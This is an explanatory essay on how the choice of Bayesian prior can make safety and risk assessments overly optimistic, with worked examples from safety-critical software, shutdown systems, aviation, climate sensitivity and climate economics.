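# How the Choice of Prior Can Make AI Risk Assessments Too Optimistic

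## What a prior is and when it counts as optimistic

A Bayesian risk assessment combines data about a system with what an analyst believed about the system before counting that data. The analyst writes the belief down as a prior, a probability distribution over the unknown quantity. Bayes' rule, which goes back to a 1763 essay by Thomas Bayes, turns the prior and the data into a posterior, the distribution that should describe the analyst's belief afterwards. Engineers use this method to assess nuclear protection systems and self-driving cars, and forecasters use it to estimate the probability of AI catastrophes that have never happened.

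In both kinds of work the feared event is rare or absent from the record, so the data may barely change the prior. If the prior leans towards safety, the result can then look like a finding of safety when it mostly reflects the prior. Whether this is a fault depends on how well the analyst can support the prior.

### The failure probability and the uncertainty about it

A shutdown system in a chemical plant has to close a valve whenever the pressure climbs too high. Its failure probability, which engineers call the probability of failure on demand, is the chance that it fails on one use. This probability depends on the system and the conditions it runs in. Suppose it is 0.02, but nobody knows this. An engineer may think values near 0.02 likely, values near 0.001 possible and values above 0.5 absurd. That spread of opinion reflects what the engineer knows about the system, so more testing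 would narrow it without changing the failure probability.

In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) treat the failure probability of safety-critical software as an unknown number and the prior as a distribution over the values it might have. The prior therefore assigns probabilities to a probability, and risk analysts use different terms for the two kinds of uncertainty involved. Aleatory uncertainty is variability in the system itself. *Methods for Uncertainty Representation in Risk Management* (2026) describes it as irreducible, meaning that more data may improve an estimate of the variability but will not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, and more data can reduce it. The prior describes epistemic uncertainty about the failure probability, which is itself an aleatory chance.

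Some theorists deny that chances exist in the world. The statistician Bruno de Finetti thought objective probability was an illusion, and *It's all in your head* (2026) similarly argues that one personal kind of probability can describe both sorts of uncertainty. Readers who agree can take "a failure probability of 0.02" to mean that the system would fail in about 2% of a very long run of uses, which leaves the arithmetic below unchanged.

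Confusing how reliable a system is with how sure we are of its reliability leads to serious errors. "This system works 99% of the time" and "I am 99% sure that this system fails less than once in 10,000 uses" both contain the number 99, but the first describes a system that fails about once in 100 uses, while the second describes one that very probably fails less than a hundredth as often.

### Bayes' rule

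In words: the posterior probability of each possible value is proportional to its prior probability multiplied by its likelihood, where the likelihood is the probability of the observed data if that value were the true one. As a formula, with x standing for a possible value of the failure probability:

p(x | data) = p(data | x) × p(x) / p(data)

Here p(x) is the prior, p(data | x) is the likelihood and p(x | data) is the posterior. The divisor p(data) is the likelihood averaged over the prior, and it serves only to make the posterior add up to 1.

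When just two hypotheses are in play, the odds form is easier to use:

P(H₁ | data) / P(H₂ | data) = [P(H₁) / P(H₂)] × [P(data | H₁) / P(data | H₂)]

Posterior odds equal prior odds times the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under the other.

Goldstein illustrates the rule with two experiments in *Subjective Bayesian Analysis*. Joan says she can taste whether the milk or the tea went into the cup first, and Harry says he can foresee coin flips by extrasensory perception. Each gets nine out of ten right. If, for illustration, the claimed ability gives the right answer nine times in ten, the probability of that score is about 0.39 with the ability and about 0.01 by guessing, a likelihood ratio of roughly 40 for both Joan and Harry. The same data still lead to very different conclusions when the priors differ. Someone who began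 at even odds on Joan is now at 40 to 1 in her favour, while someone who began at a million to one against Harry is still at 25,000 to 1 against.

Most people would not call that prior about Harry a mistake. Goldstein used the example in teaching and assumed everyone would find Harry's claim absurd, but some students thought it perfectly reasonable that Harry might have such powers.

### The Beta prior

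A failure probability can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, so a prior for it usually takes the form of a curve. The standard choice is the Beta distribution. Two positive numbers, a and b, fix its shape, and its height at x is proportional to

x^(a−1) × (1−x)^(b−1)

Suppose the system fails r times in n independent trials, and the failure probability x stays the same. The likelihood is proportional to x^r × (1−x)^(n−r). Multiplying the prior density by this likelihood adds the exponents, so a Beta(a, b) prior becomes a Beta(a+r, b+n−r) posterior. The mean moves from a/(a+b) to (a+r)/(a+b+n).

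The prior has the same effect as an earlier test, possibly an imaginary one, with a failures and b successes. *Assurance for sample size determination in reliability demonstration testing* (2019) recommends asking engineers about the mean and about the size of this "prior sample", a + b, because they can reasonably answer questions about those but not about a and b directly. The imaginary counts need not be whole numbers. In *Risk, Failure Probability, and Failure Rate*, a NASA note, Adams estimates a failure probability as the number of failures plus 0.5, divided by the number of attempts plus 1. This is the posterior mean when the prior is equivalent to half a failure and half a success.

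Suppose the plant tests its shutdown system 50 times and sees one failure, a raw rate of 2%. The regulator's analyst starts from a Beta(1, 9) prior, while the plant operator's analyst starts from Beta(1, 999).

| Prior | Imaginary trials | Prior mean | Posterior | Posterior mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half a failure, half a success | 1 | 50% | Beta(1.5, 49.5) | 2.9% |
| Regulator's analyst | 10 | 10% | Beta(2, 58) | 3.3% |
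| Operator's analyst | 1,000 | 0.1% | Beta(2, 1048) | 0.19% |

The regulator's figure is about 17 times the operator's, and nobody has made an arithmetical error. The posterior mean is a weighted average of the prior mean and the raw rate, with weights in proportion to the number of trials behind each. For the operator's analyst that means 1,000 imaginary trials against 50 real ones, so the prior carries 95% of the weight. The 50 real tests, including the failure, hardly count. (Records with no failures at all bring difficulties of their own.)

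### What makes optimism unjustified

The table does not show whether the operator's analyst has done anything wrong. If the company has run the same valve and software at other plants and logged one failure in 1,000 comparable demands, Beta(1, 999) summarises real experience and the low estimate is justified. But if the analyst chose the prior because 0.1% was the design target, it carries the weight of a thousand trials that never took place.

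An assessment is unjustifiably optimistic if it gives safety more probability than the stated evidence supports, whether or not the system turns out to be safe. "Safety" must be a definite claim, such as a failure probability below 1 in 1,000. "The stated evidence" means both the test data and any grounds the assessor gives for the prior. A reviewer can look for unjustified optimism as soon as the assessment comes out.

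A prior that favours safety is not too optimistic if evidence supports it. Salako and Muhammad say this evidence can include long successful operation in other environments, blocks of code that have already been analysed in detail, and the quality of the development process. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) suggest basing an assessor's initial confidence in a self-driving car's safety systems on the fraction of similar systems, verified in similar ways, that were free of safety faults as far as anyone could tell after extensive operation. They would then temper that figure with some caution about the quality of the records. An assessor who discards good evidence of this kind in order to look careful is being unjustifiably pessimistic.

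More often, the problem comes from parts of the prior that nobody thought about. Zhao and colleagues point out that assessors seldom have a complete distribution. They have only a partial belief, such as 80% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. Bayes' rule in its ordinary form needs a complete distribution, so they pick a convenient one that fits the belief, and this adds "extra, unjustified assumptions".

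Beta(1, 1609) almost exactly fits the assessor's statement of 80% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. Under that curve, the probability that the rate is above 1 in 100 is about one in ten million. The assessor never claimed this. The original statement left 20% for all rates above 1 in 1,000, and most of that 20% could have been above 1 in 100. The extra confidence came from choosing a family of curves. Zhao and colleagues accept that such added assumptions may do no harm when the data dominate the posterior, but they warn that with few or no failures, the conclusions become seriously sensitive to those assumptions.

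Asking experts for more detail helps less than one might hope. Berger (2004), in *The Case for Objective Bayesian Analysis*, recalls a study of vehicle fuel efficiency with roughly 3,000 unknown parameters, some with effectively no data. The team gave statistically sophisticated engineers extensive training before asking them for priors. At first the engineers' distributions were so narrow that they almost never overlapped. Two non-overlapping distributions cannot both contain the true value, so many of the engineers must have been far too certain. *Beyond subjective and objective in statistics* (2015) lists overconfidence among the well-known empirical problems of subjective priors.

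An assessment can be justified and still produce a wrong forecast. The operator with a thousand documented demands may see the valve fail tomorrow, even though the assessment was sound on the evidence available. Likewise, the assessment by the analyst who copied the design target was unjustified, even if the valve turns out to be excellent. A reviewer can therefore learn little about a prior from one bad outcome, but much more from a long series of assessments that repeatedly predicted too few failures.

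Errors in the data or the statistical model can also make a system look too safe, and changing the prior may not help. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) gives the example of a monitor in a self-driving car that either allows a planned manoeuvre or intervenes. The monitor makes 50,000 decisions and gets four wrong, with two needless interventions and two missed hazards. A coarser log would record only four failures, so the assessor could not tell how many were missed hazards. The paper finds that even a deliberately cautious use of such logs may lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions. The remedy is a better log or a model that accounts for the missing detail.

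The Beta update assumes that trials are independent, which carries a similar risk. If failures come in clusters, the formula can mislead whatever a and b are. Berger thinks choices about the model typically affect an answer much more than the choice of prior does. That remark is about statistics in general, and the prior matters more when there is little data, but a reviewer who checks only the prior may still miss the larger error.

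### Which priors are acceptable

Even a careful assessor needs a prior to apply Bayes' rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* gives the example of a field researcher who has seen a hundred ravens, all of them black. The rules of probability do not settle whether this should raise the researcher's confidence that the next raven will be black. Under some consistent priors the confidence rises, and under others it stays the same or falls.

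Classical statistics does not use a prior, but it also does not give the probability that a particular system meets a bound, which is what most people want to know. As Zhao and colleagues explain, 95% classical confidence in a bound after a failure-free test means that a system worse than the bound would have had at most a 5% chance of passing, which describes how severe the test was. Classical analysts also make judgements, about the model and about which information to take into account. An assessment is therefore open to objection if the assessor has hidden or cannot support what its prior assumes, but not merely because it uses one.

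Bayesians disagree about how much support a prior needs. Subjective Bayesians accept any prior that is coherent, meaning that it obeys the rules of probability. By this standard, Beta(1, 999) is permissible even with no test records behind it, provided the analyst believes it. Critics object that this is too permissive. One reply is that, according to several theorems, people with different priors can expect to agree eventually as their shared evidence grows. This offers little reassurance about rare failures, because agreement may take more tests than anyone can practically run.

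Goldstein's practical defence is stronger. When an analyst states the prior judgements openly, others can trace a disagreement to its source. For example, two people who differ over Harry can find out whether they disagree about extrasensory perception or about Harry's skill at sleight of hand.

Objective Bayesians want an analysis to be coherent and free from bias. Roughly, they want probability spread evenly over the possibilities unless there is a reason not to. Berger, a leading member of this school, concedes that no data analysis is truly objective and defends the approach largely on practical grounds. In a drug trial, for example, most of the scientists involved would come from the company that wants to sell the drug, so regulators prefer an analysis that does not start from those scientists' opinions. Reliability testing raises the same worry. *Assurance for sample size determination*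 calls it controversial to base the analysis of a test on the producer's beliefs, and mentions the alternative of a "sceptical prior", which gives the product only a small initial chance of beating its target. However, default priors also contain hidden assumptions, and some that look neutral favor particular conclusions.

The two camps have sharply criticized each other's practices. *Irony and Bad Faith* (2012) quotes Berger's complaint that people pretend to be subjectivists while using careless priors, and use subjectivism as "a shield to hide ignorance". In *Coherence and calibration* (2006), Draper takes the middle position that all Bayesian work is subjective and should aim for calibration as well as coherence. Calibration means that events given a probability of 10% happen about 10% of the time.

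A strict subjectivist could object to the idea of unjustified optimism because evidence supports no particular probability without a prior. The objection is hard to dismiss as philosophy, but it is weaker as a defence of a safety assessment. An assessor writes for regulators and members of the public who do not share the assessor's beliefs, so they need reasons they can check, and the fact that the assessor held a belief is not such a reason.

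## Why failure-free records leave the prior in charge

When a system fails fairly often, the prior matters less as data accumulate, until it has little effect. This is a common defence of Bayesian methods, but it depends on conditions that a record without failures usually does not meet.

### When data overrule a prior

Suppose a system fails 50 times in 1,000 trials. One assessor starts from a uniform prior, which spreads probability evenly over all failure probabilities from 0 to 1. Another uses a log-uniform prior, which gives equal probability to each factor-of-ten range, such as 0.001 to 0.01 and 0.01 to 0.1. Their posterior means are 5.1% and 5.0%, so the choice between these priors hardly matters.

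The psychologists Ward Edwards and Harold Lindman and the statistician Leonard Savage called this situation "stable estimation" in 1963. The data must strongly favour a narrow range of values, here roughly 3.5% to 6.5%. The prior must be nearly level within that range and not so much higher elsewhere that it outweighs the data. An assessor can then treat the prior as flat and get almost the same posterior.

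A Beta(1, 10000) prior breaks the second condition because it falls steeply between 3.5% and 6.5%. An assessor who uses it gets a posterior mean of 0.46%, although the system failed in one of every 20 trials. The prior's imaginary trials outweigh the real ones, as they did for the plant operator's analyst.

David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a more general theorem in 1962. As QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* explains, it concerns two people who start with different priors and watch the same stream of data indefinitely. Their probabilities for the whole future of the stream converge if their priors satisfy a condition called absolute continuity. This means that the two must agree on what events are possible, according to *The Role of Absolute Continuity in “Merging of Opinions” and “Rational Learning”* (Miller and Sanchirico, 1996).

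Safety assessors can easily violate this condition. Suppose Ann holds a uniform prior over a system's failure probability, while Ben gives a probability of one half to perfection, meaning that the system has no fault and can never fail, and spreads the other half uniformly. Ann's prior gives perfection zero probability, so she is certain that the system will eventually fail. Each successful trial widens their disagreement on this question, and after a million trials without a failure, Ann is still certain that the system will fail, while Ben is 99.9999% sure that it never will. A single failure would rule out perfection and leave them with identical posteriors.

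Even where the condition holds, the theorem puts no bound on how much data the two people need.

### What 1,000 successes can tell apart

If trials are independent and each fails with probability x, the probability of n successes in a row is (1−x)^n, which is close to e^(−nx) when x is small. A system with a failure probability of 1 in 100 has about a 1 in 23,000 chance of getting through 1,000 trials without a failure. The chance is 37% if the failure probability is 1 in 1,000, 90% if it is 1 in 10,000, and 99.9% if it is 1 in a million.

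A record of 1,000 trials without a failure is therefore very strong evidence against a failure probability of 1 in 100. But it is almost no evidence for a failure probability of zero over one of 1 in 10,000, because the likelihood ratio is only 1.1. In general, n trials without a failure hardly distinguish between failure probabilities far below 1/n. The likelihood is nearly flat in that range, so the posterior has nearly the same shape there as the prior.

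The table gives an assessor's confidence that the failure probability is below 1 in 10,000 after trials that all succeed, starting from six different priors. The Jeffreys prior, a common default, is equivalent to adding half a failure and half a success to the observed counts, as Adams's NASA formula does.

| Prior | Before any trials | After 1,000 successes | After 30,000 successes |
|---|---|---|---|
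| Uniform | 0.01% | 10% | 95% |
| Jeffreys, Beta(0.5, 0.5) | 0.6% | 35% | 99% |
| Beta(1, 10000) | 63% | 67% | 98% |
| Log-uniform from 10^-6 to 1 | 33% | 71% | 99.6% |
| Log-uniform from 10^-9 to 1 | 56% | 86% | 99.9% |
| Half on perfection, half uniform | 50% | 99.9% | over 99.99% |

After 1,000 successes, the confidence ranges from 10% to 99.9% depending on the prior, so an assessor could report the same test as a failure to show safety or as near-proof of it. With the Beta(1, 10000) prior, the confidence was already 63% before testing, and the test added four percentage points.

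The two log-uniform priors differ only in the lowest failure probability they allow. An assessor has to choose this cutoff because a log-uniform prior that extended to zero would have an infinite total. A cutoff of one in a million leaves six factors of ten, two of them below 1 in 10,000, while a cutoff of one in a billion leaves nine, five of them below 1 in 10,000. The test multiplies the odds on safety by about five in both cases, so the gap between 71% and 86% comes almost entirely from the cutoff.

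An assessor would rarely have a reason to prefer one of these cutoffs to the other, and will not soon get one from testing, because it would take about three million failure-free trials to favour one in a billion over one in a million by a likelihood ratio of 20. Lowering the cutoff to one in a trillion raises the confidence to 91%, and lowering it further can bring the confidence as close to 100% as the assessor wants.

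The last row looks odd because half of that prior is the uniform distribution, which on its own gives the lowest answer in the table. The uniform half puts nearly all its weight on systems that fail often, and 1,000 successes rule those out, leaving perfection as the only plausible explanation. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013) warn in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions* that a prior that looks pessimistic before testing can produce an optimistic posterior. An assessor who thought that a faulty system would fail about once in 10,000 uses, rather than about every other use, would learn very little from the same test about whether the system was perfect.

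After 30,000 successes, assessors who started with different priors mostly agree on whether the failure probability is below 1 in 10,000. But if an assessor wants to claim that it is below 1 in a million, the conclusion still depends mainly on the prior, even with the larger test.

### The 50:50 result

Engineers faced this problem when computers took over control of aircraft and reactors. Civil aviation required some equipment to fail catastrophically less than once in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that this figure is not absurd, because even at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems. They asked what an assessor could conclude if a program had run for some time without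 failing.

They assumed that failures arrive at a constant but unknown average rate, and that the testing matches real use. Starting from a flat prior over the failure rate, the probability that the program survives another t hours after t₀ clean hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

If t equals t₀, the probability is one half, so a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has an even chance of running for another 1,000. It has a 1 in 11 chance of surviving another 10,000 hours and about a 1 in 1,000 chance of surviving another million. To have an even chance of running for a billion hours without failure, it would first have to run that long in testing without failing, which would take about 114,000 years.

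One could object that nobody is as ignorant as the flat prior assumes, and Littlewood and Strigini themselves call it rather unrealistic. They therefore asked what an assessor must have believed beforehand to conclude, after 1,000 hours without failure, that the program has an even chance of running for another million hours without failing.

They used the gamma distribution, which works for failure rates much as the Beta does for failure probabilities. Its two numbers, a and b, act like a imaginary failures in b imaginary hours of testing. The chance of surviving another t hours becomes

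((b + t₀) / (b + t₀ + t))^a

With a = 0.11 and b = 837, the program has the desired 50% chance of lasting a million hours after the 1,000-hour test. But under the same prior, it already had a 45.8% chance before any testing. In their other example, the starting figure was 49.9%. They concluded that to believe in a million-hour system after 1,000 hours of testing, "we must initially believe" in it.

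That is slightly too strong. If a is about 0.1003 and b is one hour, the assessor also ends at 50% but starts from 25%. This prior puts substantial probability on both very bad and extraordinarily good programs, so the test has more to rule out. Even so, the assessor must give an untested program a one in four chance of running for 114 years without failure.

Classical methods, which use no prior, still need a long failure-free record to support a strong reliability claim. According to *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015), claiming a failure probability below 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000 failure-free demands for 95% confidence and 46,000 for 99%. The first figure matches the uniform row of the table. With only 1,000 successes, a classical analyst cannot make this claim at the usual confidence levels, but a Bayesian can by choosing a favourable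 prior.

### Test times in thousands of years

Also in 1993, two NASA researchers worked out the testing times without using priors at all. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, took a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Such a system runs for an average of ten billion hours before it fails. They then calculated how long a laboratory would wait, on average, to see one failure:

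| Copies on test | Expected time to the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
| 10 | 114,155 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

They thought the cost of such systems would rarely allow more than ten copies. The figures also understate the testing needed, because a single failure gives only a very rough estimate of the failure rate.

Developers usually repair faults as testing reveals them, and a reliability growth model uses the record of repairs to predict how reliable the repaired program is. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from six experimental programs. In one program, the failure probability per input fell from 98% after the first repair to less than 0.1% after the sixth. They extended this trend to the failure probability that a flight control system would need, and found that developers would have to remove 23 faults and that finding the last one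 would take about 340,000 years.

Testing tends to find the faults that cause frequent failures first, so reliability improves more slowly as testing continues. Littlewood and Strigini saw this slowdown in a command and control system. Between its 40th and 130th failures, the total test time grew almost twelvefold, while the estimated average time between failures grew less than fourfold. They also cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

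Faster testing can help if a system receives inputs infrequently. Butler and Finelli calculated that testing a system with one input a month could reach their target in 16 days if each test took a tenth of a second. But a flight control system handles ten or more inputs a second, so there is little waiting time to cut.

Their title overstates the argument if it is read as covering all critical software. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, say they never set a fixed numerical limit on what an assessor can show, which depends on the system, the evidence and the budget. They add that cheap computing has made very extensive simulated testing feasible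 since their first paper.

More simulated tests do not help if the simulation is wrong. The assessor has to trust that the test conditions match real use and that the checking program detects every failure. Ladkin and Littlewood describe an assessment in which the developer assured the assessors that some software did not depend on GPS signals. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the software soon stopped working as intended. No number of failure-free runs with GPS available would have revealed this dependence. Assessors of AI models also have to ask how well the test inputs represent actual use.

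Long service in the real world gives better evidence, but it may still not be enough. *Conservative Claims about the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, 2015) reports that the Airbus A320 family had made about 80 million flights by 2013, averaging a little under two hours, and that Airbus flight control systems had apparently had no critical failure. If all those flights count as a single test of about 160 million hours, a flat prior gives only about 15% confidence that the failure rate is below one in a billion per hour. The aircraft may well be that safe, but anyone much more confident of it must be relying on evidence besides the flight record.

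### Where a strong prior could come from

The natural source of that evidence is experience with earlier systems. A company might argue that its development method has always produced software good enough for the most critical uses, so the next product will be good enough too. Littlewood and Strigini treat each past project as a trial of the method. With a uniform prior on the method's success rate, n successes in n projects give the next project a success probability of (n+1)/(n+2). Ten successes in ten projects give about 92%, far below the near-certainty that a critical system needs.

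Even this calculation is optimistic. It assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, but Littlewood and Strigini found no convincing way to measure that resemblance. It also assumes that the company knows its earlier products met the target, which it could only have learned through very long use.

*Reliability Prediction of a Software Product Using Testing Data from other Products* (Littlewood and Wright, 1996) builds a fuller model in which similar products have different failure probabilities drawn from a common distribution. In its examples, even excellent records from earlier products raise confidence in a new one only modestly. The main obstacle is the small number of products, since even a company with millions of hours of data on three systems needs data on many more to learn how much such systems vary.

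Expert judgement has a similar weakness. Strigini and Povyakalo note that people judge probabilities well when they make many predictions and soon learn the outcomes, as weather forecasters and bookmakers do. An expert in critical software sees comparatively few products and seldom learns how reliable the good ones were.

Littlewood and Strigini accept that an assessor may start with a strong prior if it has a scientific foundation. But when the required reliability is very high, most of the case for safety has to rest on that foundation, and a clean test record cannot replace it. Some assessors therefore calculate the worst posterior that their partial beliefs allow.

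### When the size of the loss is also uncertain

A shutdown system either works or fails, but other kinds of failure can vary in size, and the least likely outcomes may also be the most harmful. The economist Martin Weitzman studied this problem in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), where the prior helps determine how much probability goes to extreme losses.

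Suppose economic growth follows a normal distribution, or bell curve. If analysts knew its spread, they would give extreme losses a tiny probability. But they have to estimate the spread from limited data, so they must average over all the spreads it might have. The larger spreads make extreme losses much more likely, so the averaged distribution has a "fat" tail, in which the probability of a loss falls far more slowly as the loss grows.

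In a simplified example, analysts know the average of a bell curve and have nine observations, whose typical deviation from that average is one unit. If they also knew that the true spread was one unit, the chance of an outcome more than five units below average would be about 1 in 3.5 million. If they instead start with a prior for the spread s proportional to 1/s, the chance is about 1 in 2,700. With a prior proportional to 1/s³, which gives more weight to smaller spreads, it is about 1 in 11,000. More observations would make the tail thinner, but it stays fat with any finite number of them.

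Weitzman combined this tail with a standard economic assumption that an extra unit of consumption becomes more valuable without limit as people approach destitution. As the losses get worse, this value grows faster than their probability shrinks. The expected benefit of protecting some consumption against catastrophe is then infinite, a result Weitzman called the "dismal theorem". An analyst can get a finite answer by limiting how bad the worst outcome can be, but the answer then depends on the limit, just as the log-uniform answers depended on the cutoff.

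William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied the same year in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*. He agreed that Weitzman had made an important point about the choice of probability distributions, but argued that the theorem holds only if the tail is fat enough and the value of extra consumption rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. Nordhaus found the second condition implausible because it would commit society to paying almost anything to remove a tiny chance of extinction, for example from an asteroid. He also objected that people can learn about a growing danger and change policy before the worst happens.

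These are good reasons to reject an infinite answer, and an analyst who accepts one may be too pessimistic. But they help much less in estimating how probable the extreme losses are. In the simplified example, a limit on the possible loss would make the expected loss finite, but the analyst would still have to choose between probabilities of 1 in 2,700 and 1 in 11,000 with only nine observations.

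## Priors that look neutral or cautious and are not

An assessor with little evidence may choose a prior that seems neutral, or one that seems to overestimate the risk. Either can add confidence in safety that the assessor did not intend. Assuming that tests are independent can do the same, though many assessors would not think of that assumption as a prior belief.

### A flat prior is flat on only one scale

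A uniform prior on the failure probability is a strong assumption, even though it looks neutral. Nine-tenths of the scale from 0 to 1 lies above 0.1, so an assessor who adopts this prior is 90% sure, before any testing, that the system fails more often than once in ten uses.

The same assessor could instead have put a uniform prior on the average number of uses it takes to see a failure, which is 1 divided by the failure probability. If that average can be anywhere from one use to a million, this prior gives a 99% chance that the failure probability is below 1 in 10,000, compared with 0.01% under a uniform prior on the failure probability itself. Another assessor could use the log-uniform prior, which is flat on the logarithm of the failure probability.

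| Prior is flat on | Median failure probability | Confidence in less than 1 in 10,000, before testing | After 1,000 successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure probability, 0 to 1 | 1 in 2 | 0.01% | 10% |
| Its logarithm, from one in a million to 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 33% | 71% |
| Average uses to a failure, 1 to a million | 1 in 500,000 | 99% | 99.3% |

All three assessors could say that they had no opinion about the system, but the last one was nearly certain before the first test that it was safe, purely because of the choice of scale. The starting confidence also depends on the scale's upper limit. It is 90% if the scale of average uses stops at 100,000 instead of a million.

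A prior that is flat for one unit of exposure can be optimistic for another. Suppose a plant uses its shutdown system 1,000 times a year, and the assessor takes a flat prior on the probability of at least one failure in a year. This implies a Beta(1, 1000) prior on the probability of failure per use, which is what an assessor who started with a flat prior per use would hold after 999 successes and no failures. By choosing a flat prior per year, the assessor has credited the system with 999 successful uses that never took place.

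Some objective Bayesians avoid the inconsistency with a rule from Harold Jeffreys that leads to equivalent priors on every scale. For a fixed number of trials, the rule gives the Jeffreys prior of half a failure and half a success. This prior is hardly neutral, since it still gives about an 80% chance that the system fails more often than once in ten uses. It also depends on the test plan, so an engineer who intends to stop at the first failure gets a different prior from one who intends to stop after 1,000 trials. Annan and Hargreaves (2020) object in *Bayesian deconstruction of climate sensitivity estimates using simple models* that the rule gives zero probability to events about which the observations are uninformative, when in practice being unable to observe something is no reason to rule it out.

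### Climate sensitivity, where the flat prior was alarming

Annan and Hargreaves work on climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. It equals the extra heating from the doubling, about 3.7 watts per square metre, divided by the climate feedback, the extra heat the planet sheds for each degree of warming. A weak feedback therefore means a high sensitivity. Researchers could take a flat prior on either one. Most who stated a prior made it flat on sensitivity, because they thought this represented ignorance.

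The choice of prior matters most for the probability of dangerous warming. Annan and Hargreaves compare the two priors over the same set of possible climates, with both scales running from 0.37 to 10. Before any data are considered, the flat prior on sensitivity gives a 42% chance of more than 6 °C of warming, while the flat prior on feedback gives 2.6%.

The upper limit of 10 °C is hard to justify, but a flat prior on sensitivity needs some upper limit if the data do not rule out a feedback of zero. Without one, the posterior has infinite total probability and cannot be used.

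Frame, Booth and colleagues (2005), in *Constraining climate forecasts*, had already warned that any probabilistic estimate of climate sensitivity depends critically on the investigators' prior assumptions. They proposed choosing the prior according to the purpose of the forecast. For forecasts of twenty-first-century warming, this gave a sensitivity range of 1.4 to 4.1 °C, close to the traditional range.

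Annan (2006), in the blog post *comment on frame et al*, praised the warning in Frame et al. but rejected the remedy, which he understood as a flat prior on whatever quantity the forecaster wants to estimate. Suppose a measurement puts some positive quantity X at 2, give or take 0.5. With a flat prior on X, the chance that X exceeds 3 is 2.3%. With a flat prior on X⁴, the chance that X⁴ exceeds 81 is 7.8%. These are the same event, so a forecaster who followed the rule would give it two different probabilities, depending on which quantity they wanted to estimate. Annan also pointed out that a flat prior on climate sensitivity amounts to a specific belief that a value between 10 and 20 °C is ten times as likely as one between 2.5 and 3.5 °C.

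Frame and colleagues favored the flat prior because they thought readers want to know what a study shows to someone who knew nothing beforehand. Annan replied that readers want the best estimate from everything scientists know. Both are sensible to report, but only the second is an assessment of the risk.

An analyst can also use a flat prior without noticing. Annan and Hargreaves imagine timing a stone that a colleague drops from head height. The stopwatch shows 0.60 seconds, with a typical error of 0.25 seconds. Many scientists would say that the true time is 0.60 seconds, give or take 0.25, but that is correct only under a flat prior. That conclusion also implies a 16% chance that the colleague is less than 60 cm tall. An analyst who starts from the known distribution of men's heights ends up with almost exactly the same distribution, because the measurement is too rough to add much.

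The flat prior, whether hidden or declared, affected climate policy because economists used the published distributions. *Probabilistic(?) estimates of climate sensitivity* (Curry, 2011) summarises and disputes a paper in which Annan and Hargreaves examined estimates that gave more than a 5% chance to a sensitivity above 6 °C. They argued that a flat prior produced meaningless results, which depended strongly on the upper limit chosen for the prior. With priors they considered reasonable, the 95% upper limit for sensitivity fell to about 4 °C. Curry objected that scientists knew too little to justify any single distribution.

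Later evidence supports a figure in between. Sherwood, Webb and colleagues (2020) combined studies of physical processes, recent warming and ancient climates in *An assessment of Earth's climate sensitivity using multiple lines of evidence*. Their 95% upper limit was 4.7 °C, rising to at most 5.7 °C when they tested the result by changing the prior and other parts of the analysis. By that standard, the old tail above 6 °C was too pessimistic and the 4 °C limit was somewhat too reassuring.

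### The record of an older system

A prior based on real experience seems safer than a flat one. A company that replaces a safety system may have years of data on the old one and good reason to think the new one is no worse. Regulators use similar arguments. In the United States, a new medical device can get simplified approval if its maker shows that it is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. French law requires a railway to be at least as safe overall after a change as it was before.

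An assessor who is certain that a new system's failure probability is no higher than the old one's might use the old system's distribution as the prior for the new one, then update it with the new system's test results. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) proves that this approach is optimistic once the new system has passed tests without failure, although it looks cautious because the prior gives the new system no credit for any improvement.

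In one example, the old system's probability of failure per use has a Beta(0.9, 900) distribution, with a mean of about 1 in 1,000. The table compares the assessor's update with the worst result compatible with the new system being no worse than the old one.

| Failure-free tests of the new system | Expected failures per 100,000 uses, old distribution as prior | Worst case if the new system is no worse |
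|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| 1,000 | 47.3 | 50.0 |
| 10,000 | 8.3 | 13.8 |
| 100,000 | 0.89 | 2.63 |

Before testing, the assessor's worst-case assumption is that the new system is exactly as reliable as the old one, so the two columns match. After 100,000 tests without a failure, the worst-case expected failure probability is 2.63 × 10⁻⁵, about three times the 0.89 × 10⁻⁵ from the simple update.

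The old system's distribution puts about 95% of its probability on failure probabilities above 1 in 27,500. Most of that 95% is on values so high that a system would almost certainly fail at least once in 100,000 tests. If all the tests pass, those values become very unlikely, and their probability shifts to much lower ones.

However, the assessor's belief also allows the new system to have a failure probability of exactly 1 in 27,500 if the old one's is higher, and to match the old one otherwise. The new system is then never worse than the old one and usually much better. But a system that fails once in 27,500 uses has about a 2.7% chance of passing all 100,000 tests, while one that fails once in 1,000 uses has practically none. After the tests, about 64% of the probability is still on a failure probability of 1 in 27,500, which keeps the expected failure probability high.

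The old system's distribution is thus the kind of prior Strigini and Povyakalo warned about, one that looks pessimistic before testing but gives an optimistic posterior.

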